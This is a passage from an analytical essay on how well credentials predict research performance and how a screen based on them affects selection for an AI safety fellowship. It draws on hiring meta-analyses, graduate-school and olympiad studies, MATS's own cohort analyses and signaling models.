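The validity of the credential matters most, and it is also the number about which people disagree most.

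| Validity of the credential | Mean quality of those admitted | Best 120: share rejected unread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 50% |

At a credential validity of 0.3, screening on credentials and reviewing 600 people does as well as reviewing all 2,200 and ignoring their credentials. The full review does no better because it leaves out useful information. If the program combined that review with the credential, its average would be 1.11. At a validity of 0.1, the screen is still better than a random shortlist, but it rejects two-thirds of the best applicants without anyone reading their applications. The conflict between the last two columns remains at every plausible validity.

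The screen's errors and the review's errors are probably not independent. Reviewers who notice a famous university may read the rest of the application more favorably, and so overrate the same people the screen overrated. Suppose the two errors have a correlation of 0.3. If the review's validity stays at 0.5, the average quality of those admitted falls only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.90. If this bias also lowers the review's validity to 0.4, the average falls to 0.75, and the screen loses most of its advantage over a random shortlist that gets an unbiased review.

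Shared errors also make a screen look better than it is. Shortlisted people score 0.12 above average in review when the errors are independent and 0.43 above average when the errors have a correlation of 0.3, although their true quality is 0.24 in both cases. If a program judged its screen by how well shortlisted people do in review, the screen would appear to improve as the errors became more correlated, even though the admitted fellows got slightly worse. To find out whether the screen works, the program would have to look at something the reviewers didn't influence, such as fellows' later research.

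*Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) shows that adding an accurate review after a rough first screen can make the final selection worse. In its example, a government wants to treat the 5% of people at highest risk. Risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a test measures it with an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. When a test that is 20% more accurate becomes available, the government uses the old test to pick the top 10% and the new one to choose half of them. The people treated are then at lower risk on average than when the government used only the old test.

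This happens because the errors have a maximum size. Even the largest error can't put someone with a true risk below 0.78 in the top 5% on the old test. Widening the first step to 10% lets in people with a true risk as low as 0.68. The government ignores the first score once someone has passed, so it has only the new test's result to distinguish these people from those at higher risk.

Neither condition holds very well here. Normal errors have no maximum, and the review in the model is much better than the credential. Choosing 120 people by credential alone gives an average of only 0.41, and adding the review more than doubles it. But the warning is relevant to a process like MATS's, where a fairly detailed machine grade comes before the mentors' judgment. If an early score is nearly as good as a later one, the program should combine the two. Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that a long series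 of steps, each rejecting only a small share, gets arbitrarily close to perfect selection even if every step is equally noisy, though applicants would probably dislike going through so many steps.

Research output may be far more unequal than a normal distribution suggests. Suppose someone one standard deviation better produces 2.7 times as much valuable work. The best 120 applicants would then account for 27% of what the pool could produce. Fellows chosen from a random shortlist would produce 1.8 times the average output across all applicants, those chosen from a credential screen 2.3 times, and those chosen after reading every application 2.5 times. If one standard deviation instead multiplies output by 7.4, the best 120 would account for 65% of the total, and the three groups of fellows would produce 2.8, 4.2 and 5.0 times the average.

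Greater inequality increases both the screen's advantage over chance and the loss from not reading every application, which rises from 8% to 15% of the fellows' output. Heavy tails alone therefore don't justify abandoning credentials, though they do make extra reading more valuable. Even the strongest applicants are often rejected, since a credential with a validity of 0.2 still screens out about 12 of the best 22.

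### Bad admissions and missed applicants

When the screen misses a strong applicant, another good applicant takes the place, so the screen's defenders consider a miss a smaller loss than a bad admission. But the replacement is usually not as good as the person the program missed. In the model, the best 120 applicants average 2.03, while those the program admits average 0.93.

With 120 places to fill, the credential screen leads to fewer bad admissions and fewer missed applicants than a random shortlist, and reading every application reduces both mistakes further. This ranking stays the same whether a bad admission is ten times as harmful as a missed applicant or a tenth as harmful.

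If the program can leave places empty, the harm of a bad admission relative to that of missing a strong applicant does matter. If it uses the credential screen but admits only 80 people, it will have about 10 fellows who are below the applicants' average instead of 18, and 21 of the best 120 applicants instead of 27. It avoids 8 weak fellows and loses 6 of the best, so the smaller cohort is worthwhile if a bad admission does at least three-quarters as much harm as missing one of the best applicants. This comparison leaves out the other 26 people who lose their places, most of whom would have been decent fellows. A program that must avoid bad admissions has a reason to run a smaller cohort or review applicants more carefully, but not to prefer credentials to some other quick check.

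The 200-hour limit may also be too low. Reading all 2,200 applications takes another 533 hours and gains three or four of the best 120 applicants, while removing about three weak ones. If a program can hire good readers for $50 an hour, the extra reading costs about $27,000, less than the $43,200 in stipend and computing that MATS offers a single winter 2027 fellow. The hard part would be finding, within two weeks, readers who judge applications about as well as the existing ones.

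### Five and a half minutes each

A program that can't find more reviewing hours could spread its 200 hours over all applications, which gives each about five and a half minutes. If it admits 120 people based on that quick read, their average quality is 2.03 times the read's validity. Matching the credential screen's 0.93 would take a validity of about 0.46, so reviewers would have to keep over 90% of a full review's validity in 27% of the time. Hired readers who read every application in full would need the same 0.46, which seems much more achievable.

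The requirement falls slightly, to about 0.43, if quick readers consider the credential and the program with the screen also considers it in its final choice, but that is still a high requirement for a quick read.

How well a short read works depends on how quickly reviewers learn from an application. If every minute of reading gave them an equal amount of new evidence, a five-and-a-half-minute read would have a validity of 0.29. The people admitted would average only 0.58, which is worse than if the program had reviewed 600 random applications properly. On that assumption, giving every application a short read is a bad idea even for a program that thinks credentials are worthless.

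A reviewer may get most of the useful information in a good research proposal from its opening, and quickly reading the answer to one well-chosen question is more informative than skimming a long application. At a validity of 0.35, the quick read does about as well as full reviews of a random 600, and somewhere between 0.35 and 0.46 it becomes a serious alternative. A program could estimate the validity of its own reviewers' quick reads with fairly little effort by having some reviewers spend five minutes on each application in a sample and others spend twenty, then comparing both sets of scores with how the applicants do in later work.

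A quick read also gives everyone a chance to make up for a weak CV with what they have written, which matters to applicants who complain that nobody looked at their work. A program might reasonably accept a slightly weaker cohort in return, though at a validity of 0.29 it would lose more than a third of the benefit of selection.

### How readers divide their attention

A formal screen sends some applications to reviewers and rejects the rest. Reviewers with a large pile can also screen informally, by reading some applications less carefully or not opening them. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) tested whether employers and landlords do this by answering real advertisements under invented names and tracking who clicked through to read about the applicant.

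Bartoš and colleagues add the effort of reading to the usual formula for statistical discrimination. Reading is useful only if it might change the decision. In a selective market, which they call "cherry-picking", a reader who learns nothing more will reject the applicant, so it makes sense to read about the people most likely to prove good enough. These tend to come from the group with the higher average. In an unselective or "lemon-dropping" market, a reader who learns nothing more will accept the applicant, so the reader should pay more attention to the group with the lower average to find the few who should be turned down.

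Both patterns hurt the group with the lower average. Its members get less attention in a selective market, where they need it to have any chance, and more scrutiny in an unselective one, where they would be accepted if nobody looked closely.

The researchers ran three experiments:

- **Czech rental housing.** They answered 1,800 advertisements for small apartments, using a Czech name, a Vietnamese name or a Roma name. When the email gave no information except the name, landlords invited the Czech applicant to a viewing 78% of the time and the minority applicants 41% of the time. Another 762 landlords got a link to a personal website. They opened it for 41% of minority applicants and 33% of Czech ones.
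- **Czech jobs.** The same names answered 274 advertisements, mostly for sales, service and office work, with a link to a résumé. Employers opened it for 63% of applicants with the Czech name, 47% with the Vietnamese name and 66% with the Roma name. They invited 14%, 5% and 8% to an interview.
- **German jobs.** Applicants with German or Turkish names answered 745 advertisements. Employers clicked on the résumé link for 81% of German names and 75% of Turkish ones. The link led to an error message, and 31% of employers wrote back to ask a German applicant for the résumé, compared with 19% for a Turkish one.

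Attention matched the model's predictions in both kinds of market, with one clear exception. Employers were just as likely to open résumés from Roma applicants as from Czech ones, but they invited fewer Roma applicants. Each group in the Czech job experiment had only 77 to 99 applicants, so the similar rates of opening résumés could be due to chance, but so could some of the gap for the Vietnamese name.

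Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that landlords and employers also differ in ways unrelated to selectivity. A landlord cares about rent and damage, whereas an employer cares about qualifications. If people thought minorities made better tenants and worse employees, this could explain why attention switched. A small survey in their appendix counts against that explanation, since landlords and personnel managers both expected to be less satisfied with minority applicants. The managers also tended to expect minority résumés to be less informative, although the difference could easily be chance. If that belief is real, it would reduce attention to those résumés for the reason Escudé and colleagues give, even if managers expected applicants from both groups to be equally good.

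The German experiment also tested an unfavorable fact that had nothing to do with ethnicity and is closer to a credential. Some of the emails mentioned that the applicant had been looking for work for a year and a half. This reduced the share of employers who clicked on the résumé from 83% to 73%, and the share who wrote to ask for it from 27% to 18%. The message may also have seemed careless, so unemployment may not explain the whole effect. It's still the best evidence here that a gap in a CV can stop people from reading further.

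A fellowship that admits about 6% of applicants is a cherry-picking market. In the two-stage model, among applicants with the best credentials, 20% would clear the review bar, compared with 16% of the rest. A reviewer therefore gets the most from each 20-minute review by always choosing from the first group. As a result, a difference of four percentage points in the chance of clearing the bar determines whether an application is read at all.

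Beliefs about the group then count twice, when the reviewer decides whether to read an application and when the reviewer interprets an imperfect one. Bartoš and colleagues therefore find that the group with the lower average does better if readers learn who belongs to it only after choosing how closely to read. A fellowship could put education and employer on the last page of the application and show it to reviewers once they have scored the rest. Reviewers could still give the credential due weight in their final estimate, but it could no longer affect how carefully they read. This adds almost no work for the 600 applications that get a full review. It doesn't help the other 1,600 unless the program has another way to choose which applications to read.

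## How well credentials predict research performance

In the two-stage model, credentials had a validity (correlation with later research performance) of 0.2. That figure is hard to check because programs see only the research of people they admit. The closest evidence comes from ordinary hiring, PhD admissions, mathematical olympiads and MATS's records of its own fellows.

### What good hiring tools achieve

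Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, combined decades of research on how well hiring methods predict performance at work, which supervisors usually rated. These are some of their average validities:

| Hiring method | Validity |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Test of knowledge the job requires | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.33 |
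| Test of cognitive ability | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |

The validities of these methods give an idea of what is realistic for credentials. A work sample, in which the candidate does part of the job, has a validity of only 0.33, and a CV line that a reviewer reads in seconds is unlikely to do better. However, an unstructured interview takes far longer than reading a CV and has about the same validity as that assumed for credentials in the model.

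Most of the jobs in these studies are unlike alignment research. A supervisor can usually judge routine work much sooner than anyone can judge research. But the studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which are similar to the mentor evaluations of fellows that MATS uses.

### Degrees, grades and universities

PhD programs also have to select researchers from a large number of applicants. The biomedical program at the University of North Carolina gets about 1,300 applications a year and enrolls around 85 students. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) followed 280 students who started there between 2008 and 2010 and counted each student's first-author papers.

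Students who went on to publish three or more first-author papers had about the same undergraduate grades as students who published none. They also had similar research experience and scores on the GRE, a standard admissions test for graduate school. Faculty interviews didn't distinguish the two groups either. Only referees' ratings did, with the highest-rated students averaging 1.9 first-author papers, compared with about 1.1 for the lowest-rated.

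Biomedical graduate research is closer to alignment research than most jobs are, because students work on open questions under a supervisor. But their output also depends heavily on the laboratory, and it builds up over five or six years rather than three months.

Hall and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 52 students at the University of California San Francisco, in which the ranking of a student's undergraduate university didn't predict how faculty later rated the student's success. This tests elite affiliation directly, but the test is very weak because a study of 52 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 70% of the time.

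The best case for using elite universities to predict research performance comes from economics. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, studied 6,320 applications to a leading PhD program. Applicants from "Ivy Plus" universities (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago) were twice as likely as others to get into a top-ten program and much more likely to become assistant professors at one after their PhD. Attending one of these universities was more strongly associated with getting these jobs than either GRE scores or referees' opinions were.

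Bai and colleagues argue that if an Ivy Plus degree were uninformative, admissions committees that favored it would have admitted people who later did worse on the job market. Those people instead did better. But job offers are also selection decisions. Hiring committees see the same university on the CV, along with the famous PhD program it may have helped the candidate enter. The degree will probably impress them too, whether or not the candidate does better research.

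Publications are a better measure of research performance. Grove and Wu (2007), cited by Bai and colleagues, found that economics students with higher quantitative GRE scores and more prominent referees published more in the long run. So the evidence from graduate school is mixed, even for a standardized test.

### Why a useful measure can look useless among fellows

Hall and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only students who were admitted and chose to enroll. Studying only selected people distorts the correlation, a problem called range restriction. This usually pushes the correlation towards zero, but it can also reverse its sign.

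Suppose 400 people apply to a fellowship. Half have a credential and half have written a good research proposal. The two are unrelated, so 100 people have both, 100 have only the credential, 100 have only a good proposal and 100 have neither. Someone later scores everyone's research. The credential is associated with one extra point and a good proposal with two.

Among all 400 applicants, people with the credential average two points for research performance and people without it average one. The program admits the 300 who have the credential, a good proposal, or both. All the credential holders are admitted, so they still average two points, though only half of them have good proposals. Everyone admitted without the credential has a good proposal, and they also average two points. Among those admitted, the credential therefore appears not to predict performance, although a credential holder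 scores one point higher than someone without it whose proposal is equally good.

If a good proposal is worth three points instead of two, the admitted credential holders average 2.5 and those admitted without the credential average 3. The program might then conclude that the credential is a bad sign, when the gap exists only because it required more from people who lacked one.

The same thing happens in the two-stage model. The correlation between credential and quality is 0.2 among all applicants, but among the fellows it depends on how the program chose them:

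| How the program chose its fellows | Correlation between credential and quality among fellows |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.20 |
| By full review of everyone, ignoring the credential | 0.18 |
| By credential screen, then full review | 0.09 |
| By the best possible combination of credential and review | 0.03 |
| By credential and review, counted equally | −0.15 |

A correlation near zero among fellows therefore doesn't prove that a credential is uninformative, because the program may have already used most of the information when it selected them. In this model, though, the correlation falls below zero only if the program gives the credential more weight than it deserves. A negative correlation that isn't due to chance is a reason to give the credential less weight, though not necessarily to drop it.

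The second row shows why range restriction shouldn't be used to explain away every disappointing result. Sackett and colleagues found that many earlier studies tested current employees who had been hired on other grounds. Range restriction had little effect in those studies, but researchers corrected for it as if it were severe. For cognitive tests, Sackett and colleagues estimated a validity of 0.31, compared with 0.51 in an influential 1998 summary. Correcting for range restriction requires evidence that the program selected people on the measure.

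The North Carolina students' quantitative GRE scores had a standard deviation of 17 percentile points, compared with about 29 for everyone who takes a test. Some of that narrowing may come from who applied, and some may come from admissions, since the committee considered the scores.

Small samples also make the correlation harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09, a program would need data on about 970 fellows, or roughly eight cohorts of 120. To detect the full 0.2 among people it hadn't selected, it would need about 190.

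### Olympiad medals

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, and counted their mathematics publications and citations up to 2015. Contestants are high-school students who attempt six problems worth up to seven points each. Higher scorers were more likely to earn a PhD in mathematics, and they published more and received more citations.

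Everyone in this sample had already made a national team, so range restriction should have made the relationship harder to see. It was still clear, which is good evidence that the score measures something relevant to mathematical research. Agarwal and Gaule also found that a gold medalist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten mathematics program. That comparison is less informative for a fellowship, because only 0.2% of the participants, about nine people, won a Fields Medal, and few programs are trying to predict anything so rare.

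Agarwal and Gaule explain why performance in olympiads might not predict research performance at all. Contestants know that every problem has a solution, have only a few hours, and can't read the literature or ask anyone for help. A researcher also has to find problems worth solving. This difference is probably larger in alignment research, where people still disagree about which questions matter and where much of the work consists of running experiments on models.

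The study also measures research by counting mathematics papers, which is narrower than what a fellowship would want to predict. Only about 22% of the participants earned a PhD in mathematics, and someone who left for machine learning could have done excellent research but barely appear in the count. The study may therefore understate how well olympiad results predict research in general, and it does not show how well they predict alignment research.

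Participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same olympiad score. If this gap comes from a lack of funding, supervision or contacts, reviewers would be wrong to discount a medal from a poor country, because a fellowship provides all three while it lasts. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the gap would raise the group's total publications by 10% and citations by 17%.

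Countries also differ in how hard it is to make the team, since each can send up to six people whatever its size. Taking part in the olympiad is therefore less informative than the score, but a reviewer who reads only the CV is likely to see participation rather than the score.

An excellent credential can have low validity if few applicants hold it. Suppose 3% of applicants have an olympiad medal, and their research is better than everyone else's by an average of one standard deviation, a very large difference. The correlation across the whole pool is only 0.17, because the medal can't help the program choose among the other 97%. A program could reasonably read the medalists' applications first, but it would still need another way to screen the rest.

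### How mentors rated MATS fellows

The closest evidence is MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the same unofficial-looking analysis that supplied MATS's admissions figures. MATS asked mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. The analysis combines the four ratings into one score and tries to predict it from the fellows' applications, in the three cohorts before summer 2026.

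The inputs were a coding test, level of education, and counts of the skills that a language model found in each CV. For the second and third cohorts, there were also reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The analysis tests each model on the same fellows it used to fit the model, which makes any model look better than it is. If all the listed inputs went in, there were five for the first cohort and nine for the others, and even random numbers would have explained some of the variance:

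| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from random inputs | Variance explained, adjusted for the number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 9% | None |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The application had no detectable relationship with mentors' ratings in the first cohort, a fairly good one in the second, and a weaker one in the third that could be due to chance. The models for the second and third cohorts include a human reviewer's judgment of the application, so they don't show how well credentials alone predict the ratings.

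MATS does not discuss education's effect separately, but it concludes that no single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. A doctorate may have helped a little, but it can't have been decisive.

The analysis also contains mistakes. The text repeatedly puts the variance explained at under 25%, although the figures for two of the three cohorts are higher. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives the first two samples as 37 and 58 fellows, not 57 and 67. MATS also says that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown and the share with doctorates has shrunk. But in its own table, the bachelor's share falls from 44% to 35% across the five cohorts, and the doctoral share rises from 20% to 28% over the first four. The doctoral share then drops to 8% in summer 2026, but the percentages for that cohort add up to only 75%, so missing answers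 may explain the drop. These mistakes are a reason not to rely on small differences between the correlations, though they don't make the correlations themselves wrong.

MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* contains a more useful comparison for credential screens. A language model read the CVs of 86 fellows in one cohort and 59 in the next, and labeled each fellow's experience with each skill or topic as familiar, applied or expert. The "expert" label depended on evidence such as publications or leadership. Counting these labels is much like what a hurried reviewer does with a CV.

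These counts explained 5% and 6% of the variance in mentors' ratings in the two cohorts, or about 1% in each after adjustment for the number of inputs, equivalent to a correlation of 0.11. Human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18%, or about 12% after adjustment, equivalent to a correlation of 0.35. Adding the counts to the reviewers' scores improved the prediction no more than adding random numbers would have.

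The reviewers' scores were much more informative than raw counts of what the applications contained, which is encouraging for programs with the capacity to read applications. The reviewers did consider publications, so credentials contributed to their scores. The comparison isn't a fair test of all automated grading, since MATS used only the raw counts and not the fuller grades that it later gave applicants.

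The type of referee can also be a credential, because it suggests where someone has worked. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the 40 fellows in cohort 9.0 with a referee from academic AI or machine learning had an average mentor rating of 7.18 out of 10, compared with 7.67 for the other 46. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization averaged 7.65, compared with 7.31 for those without one. Knowing a machine learning academic probably doesn't make someone a worse researcher. The lower average for fellows with academic referees could be due to chance, or MATS may have admitted some of them on the strength of their referees and held other applicants to a higher standard.

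### Getting in and doing well

The coding test is the clearest case in which predicting admission differs from predicting performance. MATS used a timed test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* uses AUC to measure how well test scores predicted admission. AUC here is the chance that a random admitted applicant scored higher than a random rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

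| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

People with high test scores were much more likely to be admitted, but their mentors didn't rate them any higher. MATS treats this as strong evidence against using the test. Scores were almost certain to predict admission because reviewers could see them when making decisions. Any score that reviewers take seriously will predict whom they choose, even if it is unrelated to research. For the same reason, if a program finds that credentials predict admission, this shows only that its reviewers consider credentials.

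Range restriction makes the second result ambiguous. If reviewers admitted people with poor test scores only when they were impressive in other ways, a useful test could easily show no correlation among fellows. The separate ratings fit this explanation. Test scores had close to zero correlation with domain skill in all three cohorts, and correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 with mission alignment. MATS may have accepted strong coders who cared less about AI safety and weaker coders who cared more.

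The gap in test scores implied by the AUCs allows a rough correction. If MATS's whole selection process has a validity of 0.5, the coding test's validity among all applicants is estimated at about 0.1, with a plausible range of 0 to about 0.25. The estimate is lower if the selection process is less accurate. The data are therefore compatible with a slightly useful test that reviewers relied on too much, but they give little evidence that it deserved a large role.

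### Predicting later publications

Publications don't depend on a mentor's opinion, so they could provide a second check. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses applications to predict which fellows had at least one publication after the program, with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.78 across four cohorts. MATS calls prior publication record the strongest single contributor.

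Those AUCs come from models that combined many features, and publication record was an input for only two of the four cohorts. They were also calculated on the same fellows used to fit the models, in cohorts of 42, 26, 21 and 87. With so many inputs and so few people, replacing the features with random numbers would give AUCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. For the largest cohort, in which 13 fellows had published, it would give about 0.75, and MATS reports 0.753. The models may have some real predictive power, but these AUCs aren't enough to distinguish it from chance.

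Another problem with the samples is that a fellow who appears in more than one cohort counts only in the latest. This analysis includes just 21 fellows in cohort 8.0, of whom 48% had published, and 75 in cohort 8.1, of whom 63% had. The fellows left in 8.0 are therefore probably not typical of the people MATS admitted that season. The cohorts also had different amounts of time to publish, from about six months to two years.

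People who have published before are probably more likely to publish again, but some of that relationship would come from knowing how to write a paper, having regular collaborators, or wanting an academic career. This still counts in favor of the credential if a program values publications for their own sake. A program that wants good alignment research has more reason for caution, because a fellow can do valuable work that never becomes a paper, or publish a paper that isn't useful.

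### Noise in the ratings

Mentors' evaluations are the best available measure of how fellows performed, but they are noisy. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the four ratings. MATS's explanation is a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work, or the fellow, gives high marks on all four. This seems more likely than good researchers being good at everything, because it's hard to see why technical skill should go so closely with commitment to AI safety.

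Mentors also rate different people on different projects, and one mentor's 7 may be another's 8. They usually helped choose the fellows they rate, which could make them reluctant to admit that a fellow did poorly.

Measures of fellows' research performance don't agree very well. Fellows write a research plan during the program, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between those grades and mentors' ratings in three cohorts. Correlations between the grades and later publications ranged from −0.04 to 0.08. If grades, mentors' ratings and publications barely agree with one another, no feature of an application could predict all three well.

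Random error in ratings lowers their correlation with any predictor, so the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Sackett and colleagues use a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings. If mentors' ratings are equally reliable, a credential with a true validity of 0.20 would have a correlation of 0.15 with them even without range restriction, and a perfect predictor would explain only 60% of their variance. MATS concludes that selecting people from their applications is fundamentally noisy, which is probably right, but some of the noise is in the ratings used to measure performance.

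### A plausible range for credentials

The counts of CV experience are the closest measure here to a credential score. Among fellows, their correlation with mentors' ratings was about 0.11. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises it to 0.14. If MATS gave credentials little weight when choosing those fellows, also correcting for range restriction raises it only slightly, to about 0.16. If MATS effectively screened on credentials first, that correction roughly doubles it, to about 0.3.

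The starting figure comes from only 145 fellows, so the true correlation could be close to zero. It is unlikely to be much above 0.3. Reviewers' judgments of the whole application, of which credentials are only a part, correlated with performance at 0.35 among fellows, or about 0.45 after the same allowance for noise. Work samples and cognitive tests, which take much more effort than reading a CV, predict performance about as well in ordinary hiring.

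A range of 0.1 to 0.3 is therefore defensible for a score that combines degrees, experience, publications and prizes, and the two-stage model's 0.2 is a reasonable working assumption. University name or degree level, used alone, probably belongs in the lower half of the range, since the strongest evidence for elite universities is about hiring rather than research performance. A record of relevant research may belong in the upper half, but the MATS data are too limited to confirm this.

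The model's main results hold across this range. A more precise estimate would matter more for deciding whether to replace the screen, because a quick test with a validity of 0.25 would be clearly better than a credential at 0.1 but slightly worse than one at 0.3.

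## How applicants and other programs respond to the screen

The two-stage model assumes that applicants don't change their behavior in response to the screen, and it considers one program at a time. But applicants who know that programs value a credential may get it, or decide they have no chance and stop preparing. Other programs may also be screening on the same credential. These responses change how informative the credential is and how much harm the screen does.

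### When a credential is worth getting

In Michael Spence's 1973 signaling model, a credential can be informative even if earning it teaches people nothing. Signaling means revealing ability by doing something demanding that is less demanding for abler people. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies the model to written job applications. In its version, every worker could improve their chances by putting in more effort, but only abler workers find it worthwhile.

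Suppose a place is worth 10 to anyone who gets one, and a program admits everyone with a certain credential. Getting the credential takes time, effort and money worth 6 to a strong applicant and 12 to a weak one. A strong applicant gains 4 by getting it, while a weak applicant would lose 2, so only strong applicants get it. The program is therefore right to trust the credential, and nobody has a reason to behave differently.

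The screen separates strong applicants from weak ones only if the cost of the credential depends on ability. A strong applicant who has to borrow money or give up paid work might face a cost of 11 for a credential worth 10. That applicant would lose 1 by getting it, so the screen excludes them, and the program can't distinguish them from a weak applicant.

| Applicant | Cost of the credential | Gain if a place is worth 10 | Gain if a place is worth 13 |
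|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with money | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Strong, without money | 11 | −1 | 2 |
| Weak | 12 | −2 | 1 |

If a place becomes worth 13, weak applicants get the credential too, so it stops being informative. Applicants still can't safely go without it, because reviewers might assume that anyone who lacks it is weak. The screen would separate strong applicants from weak ones perfectly at a value between 11 and 12, but a program can't count on the value falling in that range. If a lack of money raised a strong applicant's cost to 13, no value would admit that person without also admitting weak applicants.

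A program whose credential no longer identifies strong applicants can ask for a harder one. If the new credential raises everyone's cost by half, the three costs become 9, 16.5 and 18. At a value of 13, only strong applicants with money get it. The program can identify strong applicants again, but it excludes those without money, and those it admits have each spent 9 instead of 6.

The essay *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises people who keep getting rejected and have a financial safety net to start helping AI safety projects for free, which would also give them a record to show. One commenter reports working full time for five years without a salary. Another points out that people with children or student loans can't do that, and a third recommends having savings that last at least six months longer than the person expects to need. A record of unpaid work may show talent and commitment,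 but only applicants who can afford to work for free can build one.

### How well signaling fits fellowships

Few people take a degree just to get into a three-month program. In the two-stage model, passing the first screen gives an applicant a 20% chance of a place, so if a place is worth 10, passing is worth only 2, which doesn't justify spending 6 on a credential. If five programs used the same screen and each offered an independent 20% chance, the applicant would have a 67% chance of at least one place, and the credential would be worth 6.7. The incentive to get a credential for its own sake therefore comes mostly from many programs and employers screening for the same one.

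Degrees and medals take years to earn, and people mostly pursue them for reasons other than getting into a fellowship. A blog post, a code repository or a short paper is easier to produce, and applicants are more likely to produce one just to get in. MATS seems to expect some research output in practice, so its applicants have a reason to produce some even if they have little to contribute. But writing a paper usually teaches the writer something, so the effort isn't pure waste, unlike in Spence's model.

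Making a screen more accurate can attract more weak applicants. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study an institution that approves or rejects people on a noisy measure of their effort. Suppose a place is worth 13 and a weak applicant prepares only if the expected benefit is above 12. If people who prepare pass 90% of the time, the expected benefit is 11.7, and the weak applicant doesn't prepare. At 95%, it is 12.35, and the weak applicant does. Si and Zhou show that once a screen is very accurate, further improvement leaves the institution worse off, because the harm from extra weak applicants outweighs the benefit of fewer random mistakes.

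The problem disappears if the institution commits in advance to a high enough standard. Competition can have a similar effect, so a fellowship with a fixed number of places is probably less vulnerable than an exam with no limit on how many people can pass. Still, any screen that people can prepare for may be vulnerable to some degree.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In Spence's model, applicants have a fixed ability. Kenneth Arrow (1973), and later Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993), studied workers who can become more productive by investing in skills and who decide whether to invest based on what they expect employers to do. Onuchic describes discrimination in Arrow's model as an inefficient outcome caused by a coordination failure.

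Suppose two groups of applicants are equally able, but only one group has a credential. A place is worth 10 to each applicant. Preparing properly means learning to run experiments and finishing a project, and the burden of doing so varies evenly across applicants from 0 to 10 on the same scale. For applicants who get a full review, preparation raises the chance of an offer by 40 percentage points.

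The program reads every application from people with the credential, so preparing is worth 4 to them, and 40% of them prepare. It reads one in ten of the other applications as a check, so preparing is worth only 0.4 to those applicants, and 4% of them prepare. The program finds hardly anyone in its sample who is ready for research and concludes that it was right not to read more. If it had always read every application from both groups, 40% of each would have prepared.

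Neither applicants nor programs can easily fix this alone. If someone without the credential prepares anyway, their application will probably go unread. If a program reads every application this year, it will still find that only 4% of the second group are prepared, so it also has to convince future applicants that it will read what they send. Programs do say they welcome people from all backgrounds, but applicants may not believe them. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* calls this sort of encouragement "fake inclusivity" when someone without experience really has less than a 1% chance.

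The example exaggerates the effect on fellowship applicants, because machine learning skills are useful in many other jobs. If preparing also brings everyone 3 in benefits elsewhere, 70% of people with the credential and 34% of those without it will prepare. The gap is about as large as before in percentage points, but the ratio falls from ten to one to about two to one. Also, some people work on AI safety because they think it matters, whatever their chances of a place. The essay describes someone who found seven months of applications discouraging and responded by doing more direct work. That person may have become a better researcher, but a program can't benefit from this if they no longer apply.

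Arrow's argument also fits some credentials better than others. By the time someone applies to a fellowship, their undergraduate university is almost as fixed as their race, but they can still write a paper. Places are limited too, so if everyone prepared, programs would get better fellows but no more applicants would get in.

Nobody seems to have measured whether credential screens discourage people from preparing for fellowships. The closest evidence is MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, which found that returning applicants were more likely to get an offer in summer 2026. Most of their advantage came in the early steps, and it narrowed among people who reached review by streams. MATS suggests that returning applicants may have improved, that weaker ones may not have reapplied, or that experience with the first form may have helped. The narrowing doesn't show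 which explanation is right, because people who have passed the same bar should be more alike anyway. If many strong applicants give up after one rejection, a program with a careless first screen could also lose their later applications.

### When good writing becomes cheap

A written application can also be a signal, because people who are suited to a job are more willing to make the effort to tailor a letter to it. Language models have removed most of that effort.

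Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. In April 2023 the site gave workers on some of its paid plans a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job in one click. Employers couldn't see who used it. Cui and colleagues measured how closely each of 5 million letters from before and after the launch matched the wording of its job post.

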